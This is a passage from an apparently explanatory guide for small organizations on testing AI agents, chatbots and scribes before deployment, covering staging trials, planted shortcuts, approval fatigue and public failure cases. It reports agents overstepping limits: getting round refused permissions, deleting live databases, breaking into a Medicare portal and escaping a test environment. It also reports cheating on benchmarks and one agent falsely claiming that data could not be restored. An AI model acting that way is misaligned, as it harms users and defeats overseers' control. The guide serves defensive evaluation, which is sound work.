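| Total refunded | £0 | £80 | £40 |
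| Order status | Delivered | Refunded | Partly refunded |
| Lamps in stock | 14 | 15 | 14 |
| Emails sent | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Someone who read only the agent's reply would pass this case. The comparison shows that the agent refunded both lamps and put a broken one back on sale. A check of refunds alone could easily miss the second error, so staff should compare all the records the agent can change. They can export the records to a spreadsheet, or a programmer can write a short script to compare them. Staff should restore the original copy before the next run so that one mistake doesn't affect later results.

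Comparing records can't reveal everything the agent did. The two copies would be identical if the agent opened another customer's order and read the address without changing anything, or if it made a change and then reversed it. The shop needs a log of the agent's steps to find these problems, and should ask for access to one before buying.

### Adding harder tasks

Past requests are useful for testing normal work, but many are clear and easy to resolve. The shop should also include requests that might lead the agent to do something it shouldn't.

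One kind is a vague request. If a customer writes "please sort out my order" and gives no details, the agent should ask what is wrong. Any refund or cancellation at that point is a failure, even if the customer would have been happy with it.

Another test is to give the agent a task it lacks permission to finish. A customer might be owed £150 when the agent can refund only £100. The agent should pass the request to a person, but it might refund £100 and then refund the other £50 later or issue it as store credit. Agents do look for ways around a block. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, describes a user who refused several permission requests and watched the agent continue by another route. The user couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company in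 which Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. An automated check blocked the attempt.

The shop can also plant an easy but forbidden shortcut. For example, staff could put a manager's override code in the notes of an order that is four days past the return deadline. The code should appear nowhere else and do nothing except record its use, so any entry shows that the agent took the shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) applies the same idea to coding tasks. Software detects when an agent uses a planted shortcut, so people or AI graders don't have to spot cheating in long logs. This method can't detect other shortcuts the agent might find.

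Finally, the payment system could return an error after it has already paid a refund. A careful agent would check whether the refund went through instead of paying it again. Rabanser and colleagues deliberately caused technical faults in their tests, and most models coped well. The models differed much more in how they handled rewordings of the same request. The shop should therefore write each request in several ways, preferably copying the phrasing of real customers.

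### Repeating each task

An agent that handles a request correctly once may fail on the next attempt. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports on an agent that operated a computer and tried each task ten times. It succeeded at least once on about 78% of tasks but succeeded all ten times on only about 36%. The result therefore varied between attempts on about 42% of tasks.

This problem persists in newer models. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, five times on each task. Over that period, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so paying for the most capable model may not give the shop a more predictable agent. Newer models broke the rules less often, but wrong charges and refunds were still the most common violation for every model.

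Ten runs of 30 tasks would give the shop 300 results. Software can compare the records after each run and flag any unexpected change, which is more practical than having staff read 300 summaries. But as with the housing office's letters, repeats are usually less useful than new cases, so the shop should use any extra time to test new tasks.

### How often agents overstep

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, compares how often agents running on 20 models cheat. Cheating here includes tampering with the scoring, meeting a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. The average rate across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

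A shop would probably notice the problem quickly with a model like Gemini 3.8 Flash. If its agent cheated at the same rate, three runs would give about a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. At a rate of 0.8%, the shop would need about 370 runs for the same chance, by the sample-size formula used for other rare failures. Many models fall in between, and their rates are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, but Faisal gives a plausible range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The shop would need about 250 runs at the low end and fewer than 40 at the high end.

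The shop can't use these figures to estimate how often its own agent will cheat. Gray Swan describes the tasks as ordinary, but its researchers created the scenarios to test for cheating, and the scenarios are not a random sample of real work. An average can also hide a serious weakness. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, but if the shop's work resembled that scenario, the agent might cheat constantly.

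The measured rate also depends on the setup and on how closely people examine the logs. Kouremetis cites a NIST audit that found cheating in 0.3% of logs from a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 33.0% in his own tests without anti-cheating instructions. The gap is a good reason to ask what testers counted as cheating and how they looked for it. It doesn't prove that NIST missed anything, because the two audits may have covered different models with different internet access.

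A buyer can still use the tracker to compare the models behind two competing products, if the vendors will say which models they use. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. Even if a model scores well, the buyer needs to run a local trial, because the agent's behavior also depends on its permissions and the vendor's software.

### From read-only use to limited independence

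After testing in the staging copy, the shop can introduce the agent to live work in three stages.

The first stage is a silent trial, in which the agent can read live requests but can't change anything. Staff later compare the refunds it would have made with their own. If the shop gets 20 refund requests a day, it will have 300 comparisons after 15 working days. If the agent got none of them wrong, the shop can estimate that its error rate is below about 1%.

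The agent's account should enforce the read-only limit, and the agent should have only the internet access the task needs. Even a request to find information can lead to an unsafe action, as happened in the Medicare case described below.

In the second stage, the agent prepares a refund and a person approves or rejects it. In the third, it can issue small refunds by itself while larger ones still need approval. The payment system might limit it to £25 per refund and 20 refunds a day. The most it could wrongly pay out in a day is then

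£25 × 20 = £500

If someone checks the payments every morning, the shop should find a serious problem before the loss grows much beyond the limit. The limit works even if the trial badly underestimated how often the agent makes mistakes. It doesn't prevent other kinds of harm, such as emailing one customer's address to another, so emails may need their own restrictions.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum levels of consistency and safety for an agent to meet before it leaves a sandboxed pilot, and argue that more independent agents should meet higher standards. An agent that succeeds 90% of the time but fails unpredictably may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable when it acts alone. The shop should write down its thresholds before the first stage. After a major update, it should rerun the tests in the staging copy and require approval again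 until the new version passes.

### Whether people reject unsafe requests

The second stage depends on staff noticing when a proposed action is wrong, and recent experiments suggest that they often won't. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work with its coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

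Anthropic had an interest in showing that people do badly, because it used these results to promote an automated reviewer that blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also had nothing of their own to lose in the test environment. Shop staff might find a wrong refund easier to recognize than a dangerous computer command. Even so, a shop that relied on staff approval without testing it would take a large risk. If 20 of 1,000 proposed refunds were wrong and staff caught them at the testers' rate, they would stop about 3 and approve the other 17.

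*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested a situation closer to that of a non-expert organization. In the study, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, including email and a trip to the airport. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who had to approve or reject each action approved 40% of these seven. Many probably saw no harm in one of them, a call to the airport to confirm a flight, but they still approved about a third of the other six.

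Fewer requests did not lead to better decisions. In a second group, an AI model automatically allowed eight routine actions and referred the other ten to the user. Those ten included all seven unauthorized actions, and users approved 46% of the seven. A third group set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information, and chose "ask" rather than "allow" or "never" for 81% of the rules. When the agent asked about unauthorized actions, they approved 67%. That figure isn't strictly comparable with the others, because people never saw requests for actions they had already allowed or banned.

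People in all three groups reported a high level of control, so a staff survey would be a poor test of whether approval works. The simulation lasted only about 11 minutes, which suggests that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. Some of the actions looked helpful, and users may have liked the idea of them. A shop can't leave such decisions to whoever is on duty, so it should ban in advance any actions it never wants.

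Fatigue makes the problem worse in long sessions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes that users have to pursue their own goal while also checking the accuracy and safety of each step. Some stop checking altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of them, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the action would do to the files. (Some reports involved both problems.)

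*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that sending more actions to a tired reviewer can make the result less safe. The paper did not study real people, but its finding fits the decline that Anthropic measured. The shop could require approval only for actions that are expensive or hard to undo, and let the agent add notes without asking. It could also make each request more informative, for example by showing that the customer paid £90, has already received £75, and would now receive £150 in total, instead of just asking "Approve refund of £75?"

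Asking people to approve a whole plan may also help. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent rejected 39% of plans but only 3% of requests for single actions. This shows that users engage with plans, but they may not be catching dangerous ones, since they may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, such as disliking the design. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites research by Anthropic suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt agents more often.

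The shop can measure how often its staff catch wrong refunds by planting some in the approval queue, as it would plant errors in summaries. A few should come near the end of a busy shift, and the payment system must block any that staff approve. If staff approve most of the planted requests, the shop should not count their approval as a safeguard. It could lower the refund limits, use automatic rules such as "never refund more than the customer paid", or add an automated reviewer and test that as well.

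### How agent failures came to light

Most published evidence about what agents do comes from researchers' benchmarks, vendors' experiments and accidents, and very little comes from trials by organizations that planned to use the agents. Accidents that become public are a biased sample, but they can show what a trial should look for.

In July 2025, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Jason Lemkin, the software investor who was using the agent, noticed the loss and described it in public posts. The agent told him that restoring the data was impossible, and he recovered it only because he tried anyway.

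A similar case at the startup PocketOS became public in April 2026. An agent in the coding tool Cursor, running on a Claude model, erased three months of customer data in nine seconds, according to *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »* (Baba Aissa, 2026). The agent was doing a routine task when it found an access key in the company's code, used it to reach the live database, and deleted the backups too, according to *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026), a post on a programmers' website. The loss seems to have been temporary, judging from *Cruce de cables* (Wicho, 2026), which appears to describe the same case.

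The founder, Jer Crane, blamed the companies behind the tools, while many people online blamed Crane. A supervisor could hardly have stopped the deletion in nine seconds. If Smith's account is right, a search for access keys before the agent started work could have prevented the deletion. Backups that the agent's account couldn't reach would have limited the damage.

Companies outside the software industry are also at risk. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and reportedly wiped a finished season of a TV show. A loss like this is hard to overlook because the people who need the files find them missing.

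An OpenAI agent's break-in to an Australian government website went unnoticed for much longer. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. Early on June 19, after failing to get non-public data from another health agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance program. It retrieved public and non-public data and created a small test file on the server.

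OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, on September 10. The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it the following afternoon, 84 days after the breach. They confirmed the weakness on September 15. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or personal information, or deleted data.

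In another case, reported by Faisal, about 1,200 OpenAI agents got out of an offline test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement.

Comparing OpenAI's own records before and after the Medicare task would not have exposed the breach, because the agent had accessed someone else's server. The refund agent's trial therefore needs a check on outside connections too. The shop can have its IT supplier block every address except the few the agent needs, then review any attempts to reach others.

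## Deciding whether to launch, and failures that surfaced later

A trial can expose serious failures without changing what an organization buys. The Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes, which listen to a consultation and draft the clinical note, before approving 20 of them for its doctors. According to the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026), all 20 made mistakes in the test.

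Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Seventeen left out key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of two notes, and six did so in both. Nine invented content, such as a referral for therapy or the statement "no masses found" when nobody in the recording had mentioned masses.

Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, ran the tests that revealed these errors while it was choosing products. It sent every bidder the same two recordings of simulated consultations, and medical professionals from OntarioMD and Ontario Health, which advised on the purchase, judged the resulting notes. The evaluators recognized the failures, but the agency approved the products anyway. The auditors read the evaluators' comments afterward. Some news coverage nevertheless credits the auditors with finding the errors. For example, CP24's *Ontario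 AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026) refers to hallucinations that "the audit caught".

### How the products passed

Supply Ontario added up points for many different qualities, and the accuracy of the notes counted for very little:

| Criterion | Maximum points | Share of total | Average for the 20 approved vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence in Ontario | 159 | 30% | 136 |
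| Privacy, legal and bias controls | 130 | 25% | 89 |
| System security | 93 | 18% | 55 |
| Accepting the agency's contract | 53 | 10% | 47 |
| Note formats and related features | 47 | 9% | 43 |
| Interface, training and price | 28 | 5% | 23 |
| Accuracy of the notes | 20 | 4% | 12 |
| Total | 530 | 100% | 405 |

A vendor needed 371 points to pass, or 70% of the total, and no single criterion had a minimum score. The average approved vendor would have passed even with a zero for accuracy, since losing its 12 points would have left it with 393. A vendor with no presence in Ontario would have needed full marks on everything else to pass.

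The auditors recommended giving accuracy more weight and setting minimum scores. The minimum scores matter more, because even if accuracy had counted for 20% of the total, a vendor that scored zero on it could have passed by earning 88% of the remaining points. Supply Ontario rejected the new weights, arguing that its mandatory and scored requirements together gave accuracy enough emphasis. It agreed to set minimum scores in future AI purchases, but in its reply it mentioned them only in connection with security and privacy.

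A minimum accuracy score would still not be enough if it averaged different kinds of mistakes. A note that names the wrong drug might score 15 out of 20 because everything else in it is right. To stop such a product, the agency would need a separate rule about wrong drugs.

The test could also have made the products look better than they were. Vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors warned that a vendor could have run a recording several times, though they don't report that any did. If a product got the drug wrong half the time, a vendor that ran the recording three times would have an 88% chance of getting at least one note with the right drug.

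The results also can't predict how often a scribe will make mistakes in a clinic, because each product wrote only two notes and all the products worked from the same recordings. A single drug name that was hard to hear could account for all 12 wrong drugs. The result still deserves attention, but these limits are a good reason to test more recordings.

### The government's reply

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for government procurement, told reporters that the errors arose in testing, not in real-world use. According to CP24, Crawford also said that doctors make the final decisions about medication and that scribes save them about five hours of clerical work a week.

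The errors arose in testing, before anyone relied on the products, so the agency had a chance to demand repairs. The tests probably took place in 2024, the year in which *Canadian Healthcare Technology* (2026) places the recommendation. The audit report describes no second accuracy test before approval. Doctors could buy the products from April 27, 2025, according to Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123*. The audit came out on May 12, 2026, more than a year after the products went on sale.

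Clinics that relied on the approval had little reason to suspect a problem. Two family doctors who use scribes write in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run* that physicians had been assured that approved products met provincial requirements for clinical functions. The two doctors are more troubled by how much the agency relied on vendors' own statements about privacy and security. Eleven of the 20 vendors had supplied no independent security report.

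Relying on doctors to check the notes works better for some errors than others. A doctor who has just prescribed a drug may well spot the wrong name, but a missing detail is harder to notice. Doctors in Biro and colleagues' study missed two-thirds of the flawed drafts they reviewed. OntarioMD advised doctors to review every note, but the products were not required to make doctors confirm that they had done so. The auditors recommended adding such a confirmation. It would record who was responsible for the note, but a busy doctor could click it without reading the note.

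Doctors interviewed in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings* (Glauser, 2026) also defended the scribes. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician in Toronto, always reviews the notes and has corrected several mistakes, including one that listed a patient who had two drinks a week as a non-drinker. His corrections show that review can catch errors, but doctors can only report the errors they notice.

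Henry Li, an emergency doctor who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, pointed out that the tests date from 2024 and that models have improved a great deal since. That is a fair objection to judging today's products by the 2024 results, but later improvements don't justify the original approval, and newer products still make mistakes. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes an August 2026 study in which Sebastian Fox and colleagues ran 142 consultations through three commercial scribes. In one mock consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and then changed to a wrist brace, but one scribe recorded that the clinician had applied the splint.

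### Setting limits before the trial

A deployer can avoid Ontario's problem by deciding which results would stop the launch before it sees any. Once staff have spent months on a project, they may be tempted to excuse a bad result. The housing office could write rules like these for its letter-sorting program:

| Result | Most the office will accept | If the result is worse |
|---|---|---|
| Letters with an urgent court or eviction date filed as routine | 0 of 200 | Don't launch until the vendor fixes the fault and the program passes on 200 new letters |
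| Somali letters given a lower priority than their English versions | 0 of 100 | Caseworkers sort all Somali letters |
| Summaries with an invented date, name or sum of money | 3 of 300 | Launch the sorting without the summaries |
| Planted errors that caseworkers miss | 4 of 20 | Don't count their review as a safeguard |

Only the first result would block the whole launch, however high the program's average accuracy. The other rules limit what the office uses the program for, so the office can approve some uses and reject others.

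A program that misfiles 0.5% of urgent letters has a 37% chance of sorting 200 of them without an error, and each retest gives it another chance to pass by luck. If the vendor changed nothing and the office tested the program three times, each time on 200 new urgent letters, the program would have a 75% chance of passing at least once. The office should therefore find out what the vendor changed before agreeing to another test.

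A limit of zero can also reject a program that makes fewer mistakes than the staff. If caseworkers overlook 1% of urgent dates and the program overlooks 0.5%, the program would still have a 63% chance of failing the test. An office that knows its own error rate could reasonably allow one or two failures, as long as it sets that limit before the test. It could also use a simple text search to send every letter containing a date to a caseworker, and let the program sort the rest. It would first need to check that the search finds dates in Somali and in scanned letters.

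The office should also name one person who can stop the launch. Ideally, this person did not choose the product and won't look bad if the project fails. They need to see the individual failures as well as the totals, because they can't tell from a score of 405 out of 530 that a product recorded the wrong drug. If they allow the launch despite a broken limit, they should write down why.

The same person, or a named successor, needs the power to turn the system off later. Ontario's government had a committee to endorse its AI projects, but the auditors found that the responsible ministry had not decided who would track projects after endorsement, or how. The ministry had also failed to address gaps in a vendor's tests of a facial recognition system that verifies people's identity. The vendor's sample was too small and did not represent Ontario's population. The ministry says it has since planned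 a phased launch with a more diverse group of testers and other ways for people to get services.

The case for written limits and a named decision-maker rests on reasoning and examples like Ontario, not on a comparison of organizations with and without them. Limits can also be badly chosen. An office that forgot to set a limit for Somali letters could follow all its rules and still launch a program that served Somali speakers poorly.

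### Who noticed the failures

In several other cases, people outside the organization found the errors after the output was in use. The table compares three of these cases with Ontario and with an Australian trial that led to a halt.

| Case | Check before use | What went wrong | Who noticed | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian securities regulator's AI summaries | Blind comparison with staff summaries | Missed points and false information | The regulator's staff | During a five-week test |
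| Ontario's AI scribes | Two simulated consultations per product | Wrong drugs, omissions and invented content | Clinicians judging the bids | Before approval |
| New York City's business chatbot | Public "beta" release | Advice to break the law | Journalists | More than five months after launch |
| Deloitte's report for the Australian government | Review of the report, with no trial of the AI | Invented references and a court quote | A university researcher | Public within seven weeks |
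| AI notes in England's National Health Service (NHS) | Varied, including a nine-site trial of one product | Wrong drugs and diagnoses | Patients, in the cases collected | No consistent record |

The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) hired Amazon Web Services to test whether AI could summarize public submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. The test ran in January and February 2024 and used Meta's Llama 2 model. Ten employees wrote summaries for comparison, according to Language Log's *Australian government assessment of AI vs. human performance*. Five others then scored both sets without knowing that AI had written some of them. Information Age (2024) reports that the human summaries earned 61 of 75 points and the AI summaries 35.

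The assessors thought the AI could create more work, because someone would have to check its facts. An ASIC official told a Senate committee that the results weren't good enough to use, and the regulator shelved the tool, according to FST Media's *ASIC's GenAI experiment fails to pass muster*. A small organization could copy much of this test, since the assessors needed to understand ASIC's work but not how the model worked.

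Testers had spent only one week adjusting the model and its instructions, and stronger models came out during the trial. ASIC may therefore have rejected an approach that would have worked with more effort. Since none of its real work depended on the tool, ASIC could stop with little disruption and try again later. Its website now lists several uses of AI, including support for routine administrative work.

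ASIC's chair, Joe Longo, told the Senate committee that the AI's summary was bland but not misleading. But Amazon's draft report said that some of the summaries contained misleading information. The person who decides on a launch should read the assessors' comments, because a short verbal account can leave out the most serious problem.

New York City launched a chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about local rules. In March 2024, the news outlets The Markup and THE CITY reported that it said employers could take workers' tips and shops could refuse cash, both of which are illegal there. A few dozen questions from the officials who enforce these laws would probably have exposed the problem. Kevin Kim, the city's commissioner for small business, already knew of a similar failure. He had told a panel that this "can't happen to government", referring to a case in which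 an Air Canada chatbot gave a wrong answer about bereavement refunds, which led to a lawsuit.

The city kept the chatbot running after its errors became public. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reports that the mayor, Eric Adams, promised to fix it and that a warning was added to its page not to treat the answers as professional advice. When a reporter asked the chatbot whether it could be used for professional business advice, it said yes. The co-founder of a company that worked on the chatbot said the question in every conversation with the city had been "How do we get to yes?", and an organization that starts from this question has no obvious point at which it would stop.

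The chatbot stayed online for another 22 months. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), a member of new mayor Zohran Mamdani's transition team had seen the reporting and suggested closing the chatbot to save money. Mamdani called it "functionally unusable", and the city had taken it down by February 4, 2026.

AI errors can also reach an organization that never bought an AI system. Australia's employment department paid Deloitte A$440,000 for a review of a welfare compliance system, and the firm used AI to help write the report. The report, dated July 4, 2025, cited nonexistent academic papers and included an invented quote from a court judgment. Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, drew attention to the errors, according to Newsday (2025).

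The department (DEWR) had a chance to comment before publication, but its own schedule left little time at the end. Emails it released show that on July 1 it proposed sending Deloitte any feedback or edits by the end of the next day. After the errors became public on August 22, Deloitte first told the department that they were limited to footnotes and references, according to HRD's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*. The firm later apologized and gave a partial refund, and in its letter Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

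According to a document from Australia's Department of Finance, Deloitte and the employment department discussed opportunities to use generative AI on the project. But HRD reports that the firm did not at first disclose that AI had caused the errors. An organization buying research can ask suppliers to state where they used AI and to provide a working link or copy for every source. An office assistant could then check that each source exists, although judging whether it supports the claim takes more knowledge.

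In England, patients have found errors in AI notes that staff had missed. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) collected 44 accounts, not all about errors, from people who chose to respond. One person noticed a misdiagnosis because they were a health professional. *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a patient whose test result read "null demyelination", meaning no sign of a certain kind of nerve damage. The AI scribe left out "null", so the patient was told they had the damage.

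Even obvious AI errors can end up in medical records. Fortune (2025) reviewed an NHS patient's record in which an AI tool had added symptoms and a diabetes diagnosis the patient did not have. The record also gave an address for a nonexistent "Health Hospital" in "Health City". *Her doctor's AI scribe put psychedelic mushrooms in her medical record* (Gefen, 2026) reports a similar case in Australia, where Rebecca Green found a false claim about psychedelic mushroom use in a specialist's letter and the specialist corrected it after she complained.

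Before the Healthwatch findings, the NHS had tested one scribe at nine sites. Great Ormond Street Hospital's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes how the test measured time, workload, and the experience of staff and patients. The vendor's updates were switched off to keep the product the same throughout. That made the results easier to interpret, but they can't show how later versions perform. They also cover only one scribe, while Stanciuc reports that 27 are in use in England.

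Official approval may not make up for an organization's lack of AI expertise. The Ontario auditors cited NHS guidance as a good model because it tells services to use AI scribes registered as medical devices. But Stanciuc reports that by August 2026 the UK regulator had not classified scribes as medical devices. Suppliers also certify themselves for the registry that NHS England published in January, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NHS urges sector to take advantage of AI scribes* (2026).

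In most of these cases, the people who noticed the errors knew the subject or the facts and did not need to understand AI. Clinicians recognized the wrong drug, a welfare law researcher questioned the references, and patients knew their own histories. This is encouraging for organizations without AI expertise, since many employ people with the right knowledge or can ask the people they serve. But patients are an unreliable safeguard. In Healthwatch's poll, nearly 90% of people with a recent appointment were not aware of any AI scribe being used. Some of their doctors may not have used one, but patients who don't know about a scribe have less reason to check its notes.

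### Why these cases can't give a detection rate

Calculating how often trials catch failures requires knowing how many serious failures the tested systems had, including any that nobody noticed. Public cases don't provide that total, and they leave out most successful trials.

Suppose 100 AI systems each have one serious fault, and trials catch 50 of the faults. The organizations quietly fix or reject those systems, and only one case becomes public. Of the 50 faults the trials missed, ten become public. Anyone who counted only the public cases would conclude that trials catch one fault in 11, or 9%, when the true figure is 50%.

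The two trials in the table that found failures became public through unusual scrutiny. ASIC released its test report after a senator asked for it, and Ontario's results came out in an audit.

Incident lists can also mislead readers about how long detection takes. OECD's *Ontario Medical AI Scribes Found to Produce Dangerous Errors and Hallucinations* (2026) dates the Ontario case to the audit's release, although evaluators had noticed the errors before the products went on sale. Similarly, the delay before Deloitte's errors became public is only an upper limit on how long it took someone to notice them.

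Fox and colleagues can calculate how often the scribes' notes contain mistakes because they know how many consultations they put through the scribes. To find out how often a clinic's trial would catch those mistakes, they would also have to give the notes to the clinic's staff and record what the staff noticed and did.

The popular claim that 95% of AI pilots fail, from a 2025 report by MIT's NANDA initiative, is about financial return, so it doesn't provide a detection rate either. A pilot with accurate output can still fail to make money because few people use the product or it costs more than it saves. ASIC's trial would count as a failure by that measure, although it gave the regulator good reason not to use a poor tool. A scribe that saved doctors five hours a week could count as a success even if it sometimes recorded the wrong drug.

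## Tools, access and outside help that make trials informative

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that returns are free for 60 days, when the shop's policy allows 30. Any clerk can see that the answer is wrong. To get it fixed, the shop also needs to know what caused the error, and the vendor usually holds that information.

### Finding the cause of an error

Many business chatbots first search the organization's documents for relevant passages and then have a model write an answer from them. In IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a guide from the Singapore government agency behind the AI Verify Foundation, the comparison is with an open-book exam. A student can get a question wrong by turning to the wrong chapter, or by finding the right chapter and misreading it. A trace, the record of each step a system took, lets staff tell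 these apart, because it includes the passages that the search found:

| What the trace shows | Likely cause | Who can fix it |
|---|---|---|
| The search missed the refund policy | Search | Vendor |
| The search found the policy, but the answer contradicts it | Model | Vendor |
| The vendor's instructions to the model mention 60 days | Instructions | Vendor |
| The search found an old policy that allowed 60 days | Documents | Shop |

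Some vendors may not want to reveal their instructions, in which case the shop can't rule out the third cause.

Traces can also reveal answers that were right by luck. IMDA gives the example of an application that answers correctly even though its search found irrelevant documents. The answer may have come from the model's training, and the application could easily get the next one wrong. Staff should therefore read the traces of some correct answers too.

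If the vendor displays a trace clearly, a reviewer needs to know the shop's policies to read it, but not how to program. An agent's raw log is harder to follow, and a small organization may need technical help to read one. There is little direct evidence that traces help human reviewers. Ghafouri's AI graders raised far fewer false alarms once they could see what the agent had done and looked up, but people may not benefit as much. Traces also contain personal data, so the deployer should decide who may read them and when to delete them. Participants in Rao and colleagues' workshops asked how to review system logs while preserving privacy.

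A deployer without traces can still test a chatbot by changing the documents it draws on. IMDA describes KnowOrNot, a free tool from Singapore's government technology agency that removes one piece of information at a time and checks whether the model still answers. The shop could do this by hand in a test copy. If it deletes the refund policy and the chatbot still states a refund period, the chatbot is either inventing one or finding it in another document.

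### Test copies and updates

A staging copy can give misleading results if its settings differ from those of the live system. Singapore AISI recommends that testers reproduce the system's tools, filters and memory, including anything kept from earlier conversations. If the housing office's chatbot sometimes carried one tenant's details into the next tenant's conversation, testers would never see this in a copy with the memory switched off.

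The vendor or an IT supplier has to build the copy. Staff can check it by entering the same ten cases in the copy and the finished product, repeating any that give different results, and asking about differences that persist. The evidence for matching the settings comes from individual failures, such as the Toronto kidney model that stopped working because the image format was different.

Deployers can more easily find failures that a new version introduces if they are told about updates. IMDA recommends repeating the same tests after any significant change to the model, its instructions, the application's design or its connections to other software. The housing office can rerun its fixed set of 100 letters without technical skill, but only if it knows that something has changed. Practitioners at Rao and colleagues' workshops also wanted to check new features against their policies before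 they went live.

Ideally, the office could stay on the old version until it had finished testing the new one. A vendor's promise to keep a version unchanged should cover the whole product, because the vendor could change the search or the instructions and still truthfully say that the model is the same. But the office might miss security fixes by staying on a fixed version, and the vendor will eventually retire it. Even with a fixed version, the incoming letters will keep changing.

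### Test results for each type of case

Developers often publish a single score that hides weak performance on some types of cases. Schwartz and Waters (2026), in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, object to figures such as an "11% hallucination rate" because such figures rarely show what the percentage refers to or which users it applies to.

Suppose a vendor tested its letter-sorting program on 900 English letters and 100 Somali ones. It got 98% of the English letters right and 78% of the Somali letters, which makes 96% overall. A third of the housing office's letters are in Somali, so the office should expect a lower figure:

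(2/3 × 98%) + (1/3 × 78%) ≈ 91%

Anyone can do this calculation, but the vendor has to supply the separate results and should also give the number of cases behind each one. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic, which is enough to expose common faults. But even 50 results without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of about 6%.

Resaro's test of Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering software is a good model for a trial. According to IMDA, it used 200 samples in English, 100 in Mandarin, and 100 with deliberate errors. A bank with many Mandarin-speaking customers could ask for the Mandarin results separately.

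The age differences in the Boston sepsis study show how much an overall figure can hide. But the vendor chose the test cases and has a product to sell, so its results are most useful for deciding what to test locally.

### Reports from staff and customers

People who use a system every day may find failures that were too rare to appear in the trial or that developed after launch. In cases Healthwatch collected in England, patients noticed wrong diagnoses in notes that staff had already accepted. Running a reporting channel requires no AI expertise, but someone must have the time to read the reports and the authority to act on them.

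A lack of reports is weak evidence that a system works. Schwartz and Waters warn that feedback buttons and incident logs provide information late and suffer from survivorship bias. For example, a caseworker who stopped using the summaries in the first week won't report errors in the tenth.

People also need to know where to send a report. Practitioners at Rao and colleagues' workshops were unsure where to report bad model behavior, as opposed to a security weakness. Even OpenAI's warning about the Medicare breach went to an address meant for tips from the public.

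The housing office could print one email address on every letter that AI helped to write, and ask people who report an error what was wrong and what the right answer was. Each confirmed error can become a new test case. Staff should be able to report any AI tool to the same address without fear of punishment, including one they use on a personal account, because otherwise the office may never hear about those tools.

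### The Starter Kit and Moonshot

IMDA released version 1.0 of the Starter Kit in January 2026. It covers the four risks in the consultation draft and adds a fifth, bias in decisions. Testers first choose the risks that matter and set passing scores. They then test the finished application, and also its parts if the results are poor or the stakes are high. Finally, they break down the results and read the failures. IMDA warns testers not to quietly change a passing score to get a pass.

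Non-programmers can follow much of this guidance with a word processor. To test for bias, for example, staff can change "female" to "male" on an otherwise identical CV and see whether the recommendation changes. They also have to look for indirect clues to gender, such as a mention of National Service, which in Singapore suggests the applicant is a man.

For summaries, IMDA recommends checking for unsupported statements and missing facts. It also suggests measuring the length, because a summary that copied the whole source would pass both checks.

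The guidance draws on real tests by more than 30 companies, and more than 60 commented on the draft. That suggests the guidance is practical, but it doesn't show that organizations using it catch more failures. IMDA also repeats the pilot report's mistake about how many prompts it takes to catch a very rare failure.

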